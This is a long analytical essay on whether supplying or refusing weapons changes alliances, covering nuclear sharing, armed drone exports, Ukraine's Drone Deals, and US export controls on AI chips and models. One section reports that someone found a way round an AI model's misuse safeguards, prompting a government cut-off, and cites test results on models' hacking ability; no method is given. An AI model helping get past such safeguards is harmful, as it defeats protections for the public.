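Russia now has its own nuclear sharing arrangement, with Belarus. APLN (2026), a network of security specialists in the Asia-Pacific, traces the idea to early 2022. On 27 February that year, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Belarus held a referendum that removed from its constitution a commitment to be free of nuclear weapons. In 2023 Russia said that it was training Belarusian crews, supplying nuclear-capable aircraft and missiles, and moving warheads to Belarus. Kristensen and colleagues treated the warhead transfer as a Russian claim. Russia defends the arrangement by pointing to NATO's nuclear sharing.

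Belarus was already Russia's treaty ally and had let Russian troops attack Ukraine from its territory. Its president, Alexander Lukashenko, had relied on Moscow's support since mass protests in 2020. The weapons did not create the alliance, but they changed what it does and probably deepened that dependence (level 2).

Britain decided in June 2025 to buy 12 F-35As and join NATO's nuclear mission. It had retired its last air-dropped nuclear bomb in 1998 and now relies entirely on submarines for its own nuclear weapons. In *Armed Forces*, a written answer to Parliament, the defence minister Coaker (2026) described the weapons for the mission as American bombs under American custody and control, not a second British system. Although Britain has its own warheads, it would take on a role that NATO designed mainly for allies without any.

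The plan was still unfinished in the second half of 2026. El Español's *Reino Unido recupera el 'brazo nuclear' de la RAF* (2026) reported in August that Britain intended to buy at least 12 F-35As, and *Farnborough 2026* (Jennings, 2026) put the first arrivals in the early 2030s. But Air Vice-Marshal Jim Beck said Britain had chosen these 12 for training units and was still working out what force the nuclear role would need (Allison, *New F-35As not bought for nuclear role, says Beck*). When Britain announced the decision, the Arms Control Association (2025) noted that it was unclear where the bombs would be stored.

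Some in Britain would prefer to depend less on the United States. *The UK's return to 'the sub-strategic nuclear game'*, Bowen's 2026 paper for the think tank Policy Exchange, argues for a second nuclear system under British control. American officials have meanwhile tried to reassure the allies. A NATO official said the United States was "fully leaning in" to nuclear sharing, according to UK Defence Journal's *NATO issues first nuclear statement in message to Moscow*.

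In March 2025 French President Macron said he would open a debate on using the French deterrent to protect allies in Europe, repeating an invitation he first made in 2020. Chevreuil (2025) observes in *European Deterrence at a Crossroads* that allies have received the invitation very differently since the invasion of Ukraine, which forced them to think about nuclear deterrence again. In July 2025 Britain and France agreed to coordinate their nuclear forces more closely. By October 2026 British Typhoons, which carry no nuclear weapons, had flown with French Rafales in a simulated nuclear strike for the first time, according to Forces News' *Non-nuclear Typhoons fly with nuclear-capable Rafales simulating nuclear strike*.

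Engelsberg Ideas' *Germany's new old nuclear dilemma* describes a German debate about nuclear sharing arrangements with France and Britain. France opposed an earlier sharing plan, the Multilateral Force, partly because it was drawing West Germany closer to Washington. Macron has kept the decision to use French weapons for the French president alone, so a German government that doubts whether an American president would risk New York for Berlin must also ask whether a French president would risk Paris.

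None of these countries has left NATO or proposed to. They are looking for additional protection, partly because of the war in Ukraine and doubts about Washington. A change in the political situation led to these moves, not the weapons themselves, since British and French nuclear forces have existed for over 60 years.

### What would show that the weapon moved the ally

Disputes over nuclear weapons are often also about something else, such as who leads the alliance or how to treat the enemy. Comparing New Zealand with Denmark, Norway and Japan helps to separate the effect of nuclear policy from that of these other disagreements. All four countries had anti-nuclear policies, but New Zealand was the only one whose policy interfered with US Navy operations and the only one to lose its US security commitment. The argument that its nuclear policy caused this loss would be considerably weaker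 if evidence showed that Washington had been looking for a way out of ANZUS anyway.

The most useful evidence on China would be records of what Mao and Khrushchev told their colleagues in the months before and after June 1959. If relations had been recovering that spring and Mao changed course on receiving the letter, the refusal contributed more to the split than if he was already planning one. Soviet records could also show whether Khrushchev withheld the bomb to get a test ban or because he no longer trusted Mao.

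French bombers first stood ready with nuclear weapons in 1964, so de Gaulle could have waited for a working nuclear force before he dared to expel NATO's headquarters. If papers from 1965 and 1966 showed that he did, France's case would look different. The bomb would then explain the timing of the expulsion, but his 1958 proposal would still be the better guide to his reasons.

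## Drones: did refused buyers change allies or only suppliers?

Allies that could not get nuclear weapons from Washington had nowhere else to buy them, but countries that were refused American armed drones in the 2010s could turn to China. Turkey, Iran and Ukraine later became suppliers of armed drones too. Several of the countries that Washington refused also hosted American troops, so their cases are a good test of whether a supplier can lose an ally by refusing a sale.

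### A missile rule that caught aircraft

One reason for the refusals was a rule written for missiles. In 1987 the United States and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose members informally agree to restrict the same exports but issue their own licences. The tightest limits apply to any system that can carry at least 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for at least 300 kilometres, a distance that would matter in a war between close neighbours. Members are supposed to start from a "strong presumption" against exporting such a system.

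The rule covers unmanned aircraft as well as rockets because a cruise missile is an unmanned aircraft. In 1987 few people were thinking of a large drone that could fire its weapons and return, as the American MQ-9 Reaper does. The Reaper carries about 1,700 kilograms, so it fell under the same restrictions as a missile built to deliver a nuclear warhead.

The regime does not explain every refusal, though. In 2013 the United Arab Emirates agreed to buy a version of the Predator, a smaller American drone light enough to stay under the threshold. Washington chose to sell it only unarmed, though the regime did not require this. China never joined the regime, but the drones it sold most widely, the CH-4 and the Wing Loong II, have advertised payloads of about 345 and 480 kilograms. Even a member could have sold drones of that size without defying the presumption of refusal.

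### Who got armed drones, and from whom

Before 2011, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones, according to *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020). Another 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019. Eleven of them bought from China, and the United States sold to just one.

Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, used data for 1994 to 2019 to study which countries pursue and obtain armed drones. Until 2010, a country's type of government made no significant difference. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to seek and get them. The researchers attribute the change to China's entry into the market, which made drones easier to get mainly for non-democracies. A wish for status and security threats such as terrorism also mattered.

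The finding for the earlier period is weaker than the later one because only three countries had armed drones by then, all of them democracies, which left few cases where an effect could show up. The study did, however, also count countries that had tried to get armed drones and not yet succeeded. The later finding fits the middle view well, since a new supplier rose through what Krause calls the producer tiers and buyers went to it.

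These data show who obtained drones, but not who asked the United States first. Myanmar, for example, bought Chinese armed drones but had no prospect of buying American ones, so the United States could not have lost it as a customer. To learn how a refusal affects an alliance, we need to look at buyers that were already close to the United States.

### Four buyers and their American bases

Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Iraq and Jordan all worked closely with American forces, but none of them could buy armed American drones. All four bought Chinese ones in the 2010s.

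| Buyer | Chinese armed drones | Ties with the United States afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | CH-4 and Wing Loong II | American troops returned in 2019, and the two governments signed a defence agreement in 2025 |
| United Arab Emirates | Wing Loong I and II | A new defence cooperation agreement took effect in 2019, and American forces stayed at Al Dhafra air base |
| Iraq | CH-4 | American troops stayed to fight Islamic State, but in 2024 the governments agreed to wind down the coalition's mission |
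| Jordan | CH-4 | A 2021 agreement gave American forces wide access to Jordanian bases |

So three of the four strengthened their military ties with the United States after buying from China. They also kept buying American weapons. Saudi Arabia was the largest customer for American arms in 2021–25, and Jordan ordered new F-16s.

The threats that refused buyers faced explain fairly well why they changed suppliers but not allies. In September 2019 drones and missiles hit two of Saudi Arabia's main oil plants, an attack that Washington and Riyadh blamed on Iran. Chinese strike drones were no help against that kind of attack, and China did not offer to defend the kingdom. The United States sent air-defence batteries and troops.

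Iraq is the exception, but the drone that strained its relations with Washington was American. In January 2020 the United States used a drone to kill the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani and a senior Iraqi militia leader at Baghdad airport. Two days later Iraq's parliament voted to expel foreign troops. Iraqis objected to a killing on their soil, and would presumably have been as angry if a piloted aircraft had done it. Iraq's Chinese drones can hardly have weakened its ties to the United States, because by 2019 only one of them was fully fit for missions, according to the Pentagon's inspector general. Jordan was so dissatisfied with its Chinese CH-4s that it put them up for sale the same year.

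The United Arab Emirates came closest to a real shift towards China. In 2021 American officials concluded that China was secretly building a military facility at a port near Abu Dhabi, and work stopped after they complained. Talks on selling the Emirates the F-35 stalled that year, largely because the country used telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and the Emirates ordered 80 French Rafales instead. Chinese technology therefore limited what Washington would share (level 2), but the dispute was much more about the port and Huawei than about drones. In 2024 the United States named the Emirates a "major defense partner", a status it had previously given only to India.

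Washington did lose some control over how its partners fought. Buyers of American drones have to accept conditions on their use. The Emirates flew Chinese drones in Libya's civil war to support a commander trying to overthrow the UN-recognised government.

### Washington loosens its rules

The United States relaxed its policy in several steps, usually citing Chinese competition. In 2015 President Obama allowed sales of armed drones case by case, if buyers gave assurances about how they would use them. In 2018 President Trump let manufacturers sell directly to foreign governments. In 2020 his administration decided to treat drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as if they were below the regime's threshold. This removed the presumption of refusal for the Reaper, whose top speed is under 500, without changing the regime's text, which would have needed every member's agreement. In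 September 2025 the State Department began to review large military drones much as it reviews piloted aircraft.

Looser rules did not always lead to sales. In November 2020 the State Department approved 18 Reaper-type drones for the Emirates in a package with F-35 fighters, but both sales stalled. But India agreed to buy 31 of the drones in 2024, and Saudi Arabia asked for more than 100 in 2025, a decade after it first bought Chinese drones.

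By 2026 the Pentagon also wanted to buy foreign drones. Livingstone (2026) reported in *These are Ukraine’s $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* that the United States and its allies asked Ukraine for help after using up billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days of war with Iran.

### A refused buyer becomes a supplier

Turkey was among the countries that could not get armed American drones, because opposition in Congress blocked its requests in the early 2010s. The Turkish company Baykar developed its own drone, the Bayraktar TB2, which costs a few million dollars and carries about 150 kilograms. Baykar has sold it to more than 30 countries. If supplying a popular new weapon wins allies, Turkey should have gained several.

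Azerbaijan, which looks like the best example of drone sales changing an alliance, had already signed a mutual-assistance treaty with Turkey in 2010, ten years before it bought the TB2. It used TB2s and Israeli drones to defeat Armenian forces in 2020, and in 2021 it signed a declaration with Turkey promising mutual help against attack. The United Arab Emirates also bought TB2s, but only after it reconciled with Turkey in 2021. Not long before, the two countries had backed opposite sides in Libya, where one side used Chinese drones and the other used Turkish ones.

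Other buyers bought Turkish drones without aligning with Turkey. Ethiopia reportedly flew Turkish, Chinese and Iranian drones in the same civil war. Ukraine bought TB2s before Russia's full-scale invasion and used them against Russian columns in 2022, but Turkey never joined the Western sanctions on Russia.

The cost argument implies that cheap weapons let weak states do without a protector. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger all flew TB2s, sent French troops home and in 2023 signed a mutual-defence pact with one another, but the drones don't seem to explain why Mali and Niger broke with France. Mali brought in Russian mercenaries in late 2021 and ended its defence agreements with France in May 2022, months before its TB2s arrived. Niger did have the drones first, but it seems to have changed protectors rather than become able to defend itself. It broke with France and the United States only after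 a military coup in July 2023, and its new rulers turned to Russia for instructors and air defences.

The strongest candidate for a level 3 change is Armenia, which was attacked with drones. It belonged to a Russian-led alliance, the Collective Security Treaty Organization. Azerbaijan defeated Armenia in 2020, attacked Armenia's own territory in 2022, and took the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023 while Russian peacekeepers stood by. In February 2024 Armenia's prime minister said that his country had frozen its participation in the alliance.

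Drones helped Azerbaijan win the war that began Armenia's break with Russia. Azerbaijan might have won without them, since it had oil money, a much larger defence budget and Turkish support. Armenia also complained that Russia had failed to help, and by 2022 most of Russia's army was in Ukraine. So drones probably helped to end the alliance in practice, but it would be hard to show that it would have survived without them. Arming Azerbaijan mattered most to its enemy, Armenia, just as supplying F-104s to Pakistan mattered most to India, which turned to Moscow.

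### Shaheds for Russia

Iran began supplying Russia with Shahed attack drones in 2022, when Russia was running short of missiles and had few other sellers. The Shahed flies into its target and explodes, and it costs tens of thousands of dollars, compared with a million or more for a cruise missile. Iran also helped Russia set up a factory at Yelabuga, east of Moscow, to build the drones.

In January 2025 Russia and Iran signed a 20-year partnership treaty. They promised to cooperate on defence and not to help anyone who attacked the other, but they did not promise to fight for each other. The promise not to help an attacker was already in their 2001 treaty. When Israel and then the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, Russia condemned the attacks and did little else.

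By that time Russia was making most of its Shaheds itself. Iran had lost much of its bargaining power by handing over the design. Britain had done something similar when it sold Moscow the Nene jet engine.

North Korea got a stronger treaty from Russia than Iran did. It sent Russia millions of artillery shells, an old weapon, and in June 2024 the two governments signed a treaty in which each promised to help the other if attacked. North Korean soldiers were fighting for Russia within months. The comparison is imperfect because North Korea was more willing than Iran to tie itself to Russia. Still, Iran supplied the newer weapon, drones, and got the weaker treaty, which suggests that the weapon's novelty had little effect on the terms.

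### Ukraine starts selling

Ukraine, which has gone from recipient to supplier, is the most recent test. It had little experience with drones when Russia invaded in 2022, and four years later it was offering other governments what it had learned from shooting down Shahed drones.

Its best opportunity came in 2026, when Iran attacked the Gulf states with the same drones. A Patriot missile costs roughly $4 million, as much as 4,000 of the $1,000 interceptors that Livingstone describes. A Gulf state could miss each drone several times with these interceptors and still save a great deal of money. It would still need Patriots for ballistic missiles, which the cheap interceptors cannot stop.

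The Emirates beat Saudi Arabia and Qatar to exclusive Gulf rights to the interceptor drones made by the Ukrainian company Skyfall, but there was a severe shortage of operators for the first deliveries, according to Intelligence Online's *Abu Dhabi s'offre l'exclusivité des intercepteurs ukrainiens de Shahed* (2026). Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity would predict this kind of problem, since air defence with thousands of small drones needs people and procedures that few armies have.

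Ukraine calls its drone agreements with other countries Drone Deals. It proposed the first one to the United States in 2025 and signed the first ten-year agreements with the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Drone Deal*. Azerbaijan, Lithuania and Latvia followed, then Denmark, Estonia and the Netherlands on 7 July 2026, during a NATO summit in Ankara. In early August the total was nine, with about 15 more in preparation, according to РБК-Україна's *Зеленський розкрив найближчі перспективи Drone Deals*.

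At least two more countries have since signed Drone Deals, bringing the total to at least eleven: Norway (Первак, *Україна і Норвегія підписали Drone Deal*) and, on 23 September, Finland (Чиренко, 2026, *Україна уклала чергову "дронову" оборонну угоду*). Canada may be another. In September it signed a declaration that Kyiv called a first step towards a Drone Deal, and *Made in Canada, designed in Ukraine, sent to front* (Mukhina, 2026) reported a new agreement in November to build Ukrainian drones in Canada for Ukraine's army.

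In June President Zelensky said that Ukraine was cooperating with 27 countries in the Drone Deal format, 15 of them in NATO (BlackSeaNews, *До Drone Deal долучилися 27 країн*). But only six had signed by the beginning of July, so most of the 27 must have been at an earlier stage. In July a Ukrainian official set a target of signing drone agreements with at least seven NATO members by the end of the year (European Pravda, *Ukraine aims to sign drone agreements with seven NATO countries*, 2026). Ukraine has already met that target if Latvia and Lithuania count towards it.

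In July, Ukraine also reached drone agreements with the United States and the European Union, neither of which is among the nine. The American agreement is only a statement of intent. According to Raufoglu's *US, Ukraine Reach Breakthrough Agreement On Drone Cooperation*, it opens the way for Ukraine to send combat drones to the United States for testing, and perhaps for the two countries to produce them jointly later. Even this was progress, because in May the head of a Ukrainian defence industry group had told RBC-Ukraine that there was still no political framework for supplying Ukrainian weapons to the United States.

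### What the Drone Deals commit anyone to

The terms of Ukraine's deals are closer to those of a long supply contract with training attached than to those of a military alliance. RBC-Ukraine presents the deals as a way to build new military alliances, and they may be alliances in the everyday sense of the word. In early July they did not yet include drone deliveries. According to the news site DroneXL (2026), Ukraine was selling the system around the aircraft, meaning radar coverage, sensors, ground stations and experience.

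Latvia has published the most detail. Its ten-year agreement with Ukraine covers joint research, intelligence sharing, training and easier export licences for weapons Latvian forces need. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Latvia and Ukraine to sign defence cooperation agreement* (2026) lists these and other forms of help, but no promise to fight.

Even the financial promises are tentative. Zelensky said Drone Deals would fix an annual sum for a set number of years. But in a text published by the Latvian Cabinet of Ministers, Latvia only "intends" to spend at least 5 per cent of its 2027 defence budget on the agreement, and the amount can be renewed each year. Any spending also needs the government's explicit approval and, in some cases, parliament's. Latvia plans to spend about €110 million in the first two years.

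Lithuania's agreement goes a little further in practice. Ukrainian military experts will work in Lithuania to help build its defences, and Lithuanian factories may produce Ukrainian strike, naval and interceptor drones, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *The President of Ukraine and the President of Lithuania Signed an Agreement* (2026). The council describes the principle as reciprocity, meaning that Ukraine helps the countries that help it.

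Ukraine keeps some control over what it sells. Under rules Ukraine adopted in July, Janes reported, Drone Deal partners can buy directly from Ukrainian manufacturers, but the state still licenses the exports. Zelensky had said that agreements between governments would set the terms, to keep Ukrainian weapons out of Russian hands, according to C4ISRNET (2026). A Gulf state that wants the newest interceptors may therefore have to be careful about its military ties with Moscow. That would constrain all three Gulf signatories, because they had stayed neutral over the invasion.

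But Ukraine is in a weak position to make political demands of its European customers, because it depends on them far more than they depend on it. The *Agreement on Enhanced Defence and Security Cooperation between Ukraine and Denmark*, from the Danish Prime Minister's Office, puts Danish support since 2022 at about €11 billion, €9.9 billion of it military.

The deals clearly reach level 1, because Ukraine has become a supplier to countries that used to buy little or nothing from it. Whether the European deals reach level 2 depends on what counts as an alliance. All seven European signatories other than Azerbaijan had already signed security agreements with Ukraine in 2024, which generally promised consultations within 24 hours if Russia attacked again. If those agreements count as loose alliances, the drone deals changed their terms by adding Ukrainian trainers, shared intelligence and joint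 factories. The security agreements followed the threat posed by Russia's invasion and preceded the drone deals.

The Gulf states had no alliance with Ukraine to change, and their deals with it have not replaced their alliance with the United States. Ukrainian technology has helped to defend American bases in the Middle East, according to CBS News' *Ukraine ready to sign landmark drone defense deal with U.S*. The Washington Institute's *Helping the Gulf and Ukraine Build Their Counter-Drone Partnership* urges the United States to encourage the cooperation, which suggests that it does not treat Ukraine as a rival protector. The Gulf states are also spending heavily on other suppliers. They have announced or approved more than $5 billion of defence contracts since the war began, according to Шподарева (2026), in *Мільярди на захист від дронів*. In November a Middle Eastern government ordered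 $405 million of American anti-drone lasers, according to Militarnyi's *Unknown Middle Eastern Country Orders LOCUST Laser Systems to Counter Drones* (2026).

### Is it too early to judge?

It is too early to tell whether Ukraine's Drone Deals will lead to new alliances. The oldest are less than a year old, whereas India signed its treaty with Moscow nine years after its first big Soviet arms deal, and Egypt signed its own after 16 years. The absence of a new defence pact after a few months is therefore almost no evidence about what will happen by 2036.

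The objection is weaker for the Chinese sales, most of which are now about ten years old. China has not signed a defence pact with any of its 11 drone customers from 2011–19, and its only such pact is still the 1961 one with North Korea. If the customers decided independently, zero pacts among 11 customers gives a 95 per cent upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/11), or about 24 per cent, on the chance that a sale leads to a pact within ten years. So the record rules out such sales usually leading to alliances in that time, but it is consistent with one in five doing so. China is also a poor test in one respect, because it generally avoids defence pacts, and some of its customers might have accepted one if China had offered it.

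A change could also come from the buyers. If cheap interceptors made the Gulf states safe from Iranian drones, they might decide they needed American bases less, as the cost argument predicts when prices fall. But they would probably also need a defense against ballistic missiles, and Ukraine has none to sell. On the day Denmark signed its Drone Deal, the office of the President of Ukraine (2026) said Ukraine urgently needed more interceptor missiles for its own Patriots.

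## Export controls on AI chips and models, and how allies have responded

Countries that could not buy armed drones from the United States bought them from China, and the seller could not easily take them back after delivery. A country that buys AI chips can also keep them. But most people use the best AI models over the internet, on machines owned by the developer or a cloud company. In June 2026 the American government showed that it could end this access within hours, for allies as well as rivals.

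### What a supplier can take back

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending listed goods, technology or access abroad. In AI, a government can control chips and the machines that make them, the weights of a model (the numbers that make it up), access to a model hosted on someone else's computers, and the publication of weights. If a government allows one of these and later refuses it, the effects differ greatly depending on which one it is.

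| What the buyer has | What the supplier's government can still do | How soon the buyer feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Stop further deliveries | Over a few years, as newer chips outclass the old ones |
| Chipmaking machines | Stop spare parts and visits by the maker's engineers | Within weeks or months |
| A private copy of a model's weights | Order the holder to stop using it | At once if the holder obeys, otherwise never |
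| Hosted access | Order the developer to switch it off | Within hours |
| Published weights | Keep back the next version | When the copy becomes outdated |

Published model weights resemble the strong encryption software of the 1990s. The United States classed that software as a munition and restricted its export. But researchers published the methods, programmers shared the code, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

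### American rules from 2022 to 2026

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. It added more controls in October 2023 and twice in late 2024, according to the law firm King & Spalding. It could not control the equipment alone, because the Dutch company ASML dominates lithography, the step that prints circuits onto silicon, and Japan makes other essential machines. In early 2023 Washington persuaded the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict equipment sales to China too. This is probably the clearest level 2 change that AI controls have produced, since allies accepted new joint limits on trade with a rival. A Western committee called COCOM had already coordinated similar limits on technology for the Soviet bloc during the Cold War.

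In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to extend export controls on AI to the whole world with its AI Diffusion Framework. With some exceptions, exporters would have needed licences to send advanced chips anywhere but 18 allied countries, and most other countries would have had a quota of computing power, according to Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025). Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, faced a near-total ban. The framework also controlled model weights for the first time, but only unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it exempted open-source models, according to Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models*.

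To get a sense of that threshold, take Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023. If it manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, the threshold comes to

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 8,000 chip-years. A developer with 30,000 of these chips would reach it in a little over three months.

The framework's top tier did not match the list of America's allies. It included Ireland, which is neutral, Taiwan, which has no American defence pact, and New Zealand, which Washington stopped promising to defend in 1986. It left out 19 of America's 31 NATO allies, among them Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states. Officials seem to have cared more about the risk of chips leaking to China, and about each country's importance to the chip industry, than about defence treaties. Several allies in the middle tier protested, but none threatened to leave NATO. This is weak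 evidence about how allies react to being denied chips, because the quotas never took effect.

In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to start, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls inside the Commerce Department, did not formally remove most of the framework until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also deleted the export classification for AI model weights at that time. Many accounts call the May 2025 announcement a rescission.

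Between those dates, US policy put more emphasis on selling AI technology abroad. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of American chips, cloud services, models and applications as packages, so that other countries would build on American technology rather than China's. That November the department approved chip sales to two state-backed companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful but older chip, to approved customers in China.

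The November 2026 rule restored licence requirements for groups of countries that include China and the Gulf monarchies. Citing the risk that chips would be diverted, it added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. Brazil and Thailand have old defence treaties with the United States.

The same rule also deals with Chinese companies that rent chips instead of buying them. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800,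 so the threshold is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

BIS (2026) presented this as a way to stop companies from getting around the existing chip rules through third countries. It means that a data centre in Norway or Japan could lose its supply of American chips if it takes on a big Chinese customer. To keep its supplier, an allied company must therefore let the US government influence whom it serves.

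### Nineteen days in June

Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, had given its Mythos 5 model only to selected organisations that defend computer networks and infrastructure, because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws. On 9 June 2026 it released Fable 5, a similar model with safeguards against misuse, to the general public. Within three days Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had reportedly told the government about a way round the safeguards.

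The administration said officials first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it refused. A White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required it to get a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models kept working.

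The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic described it as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its faults, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same faults. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said it could make a cyber weapon work. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. The New York Times later reported that some of the officials involved had come to see the document that had raised the alarm as misleading.

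On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the exemption covered only Mythos 5, and Anthropic described the organisations that would get the model as American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. Allied governments and companies were still waiting for access. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Fable 5 returned with tighter safeguards.

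Washington kept its influence over who gets new models. On the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI released its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request, and told the government who the partners were. In early August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models but did not publish it, so allies cannot read the rules that may decide when they get the next model. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

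### Why the order covered allies

In *The Anthropic episode*, the French law professor Christakis argues that Washington was not targeting its allies. Officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from everybody, so he infers that they wanted it off for everybody and used the strongest tool available. He notes that American law gave the government no quick way to recall an AI model from Americans. The president could have used emergency economic powers only after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, and the Defense Production Act mainly lets the government compel companies to produce things, not stop them. Export controls were available immediately, but they distinguish people by nationality.

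This explains well why the order applied to foreigners, but less well why it included Canadians and Germans. Export rules often treat countries differently, as the Diffusion Framework had the year before. The department could have exempted close allies in the same letter. An exemption might not have kept the models running, since Anthropic would still have had to check each user's nationality, but it would have been a sign that someone had considered the allies. The order made no exception for Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Christakis also criticises the failure to consult allies or at least warn them.

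The order was legally new in two ways. It relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia to require a licence for every foreigner, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. More importantly, it treated the use of a model as an export. Someone in Paris who asks Fable a question gets an answer but never receives the weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 BIS had advised companies that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

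Legal scholars disagreed about how far the law reached. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considered it "a considerable stretch" to treat a question and its answer as a release of technology. The department's best reply would be distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the rules already let a foreigner in the United States have a program's object code, the version that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the controlled source code from it. The essay argues that since this possibility doesn't make object code an export, the possibility of distillation should not make a conversation with a model an export either.

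One of Anthropic's American customers, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond the government's powers. The department lifted the controls a week later.

### What allies said and what they did

European politicians who agree on little else reacted angrily. At the G7 summit in France that week, President Macron called the order "strictly nationalist", though he welcomed Washington's recognition of the dangers of such models (Newsday, 2026). He also warned that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that it could be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). This was a threat to take business elsewhere (level 1). But he was asking for more access to American models, and he proposed closer cooperation between the governments' security agencies.

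French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. The French and German digital ministers opened VivaTech, a large technology conference in Paris, with a joint appeal for European sovereignty in AI, the subject of Davies (2026), in *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*. Several organisations then announced that they were leaving American suppliers:

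- France's domestic intelligence service will replace data-analysis tools from the American company Palantir with those of ChapsVision, a French firm.
- The luxury group LVMH is moving its cloud service to Scaleway, a French provider.
- A French newspaper, an insurer and a large hospital are also moving to Scaleway.

These are real changes of supplier, but the June order probably did not cause them. The Innovator's *Key Takeaways From VivaTech 2026* (2026) reported them within a week or so of the order, and a company the size of LVMH doesn't usually choose a cloud provider in a few days. The European Commission had announced plans for home-grown AI before 12 June, and a French programme to get large companies to buy from French technology firms dates from 2023. France renewed its Palantir contract in 2025, so that change may take several years. None of these purchases replaces what Anthropic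 withdrew. The order probably made such decisions easier to defend in public. Macron did promise more money for French AI, but better evidence of an effect would be government AI budgets for 2027 well above what was planned in the spring.

Europe's computing plans would change its dependence on the United States but not end it. The Commission wants to build "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI. Most of their chips will presumably come from Nvidia, because Europe makes nothing comparable yet. Scaleway has, however, agreed to install the first servers from VSORA, a French chip designer. Washington could still block sales of the next generation of chips to Europe. But a European model on European-owned machines would keep running, so Europe would have years rather than hours to respond. Europe could also bargain, since American chipmakers depend on machines from the Dutch company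 ASML.

Official cooperation on AI continued. On 23 July, three weeks after access returned, the British and American government institutes that test AI published a joint assessment of a new Chinese model.

### Chinese open-weight models as insurance

That model was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which planned to publish the weights by 27 July. An open-weight model appeals to a government that worries about being cut off, because nobody can recall a copy. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the June order pushed European and Asian customers towards such models. That is plausible, but Chinese models were also cheap and improving quickly, so their use would probably have grown anyway. One test of the order's effect would be whether use rose faster after 12 June in allied countries than in the United States, where customers lost the same models but had less reason to expect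 to lose them again.

Any government could run such a model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes half a byte, the weights fill 1,400 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so 18 are enough to store one copy. The chip rules still matter for serving millions of users, which would take many thousands more chips.

The joint assessment shows how much security capability a country would give up by relying on Kimi K3.

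| Test of hacking ability | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Recent browser flaws that the model exploited fully, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated company network of 32 steps | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete break-ins, out of ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get quite these results. But Mythos 5 was valuable to allies mainly for finding flaws before attackers did, and Kimi K3 looks like a poor substitute for that. The gap may matter much less for translation or office work. An ally might sensibly keep paying for the American model and hold the Chinese one in reserve, in which case it would hardly appear to have changed supplier.

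### Galileo, or duplication without a break

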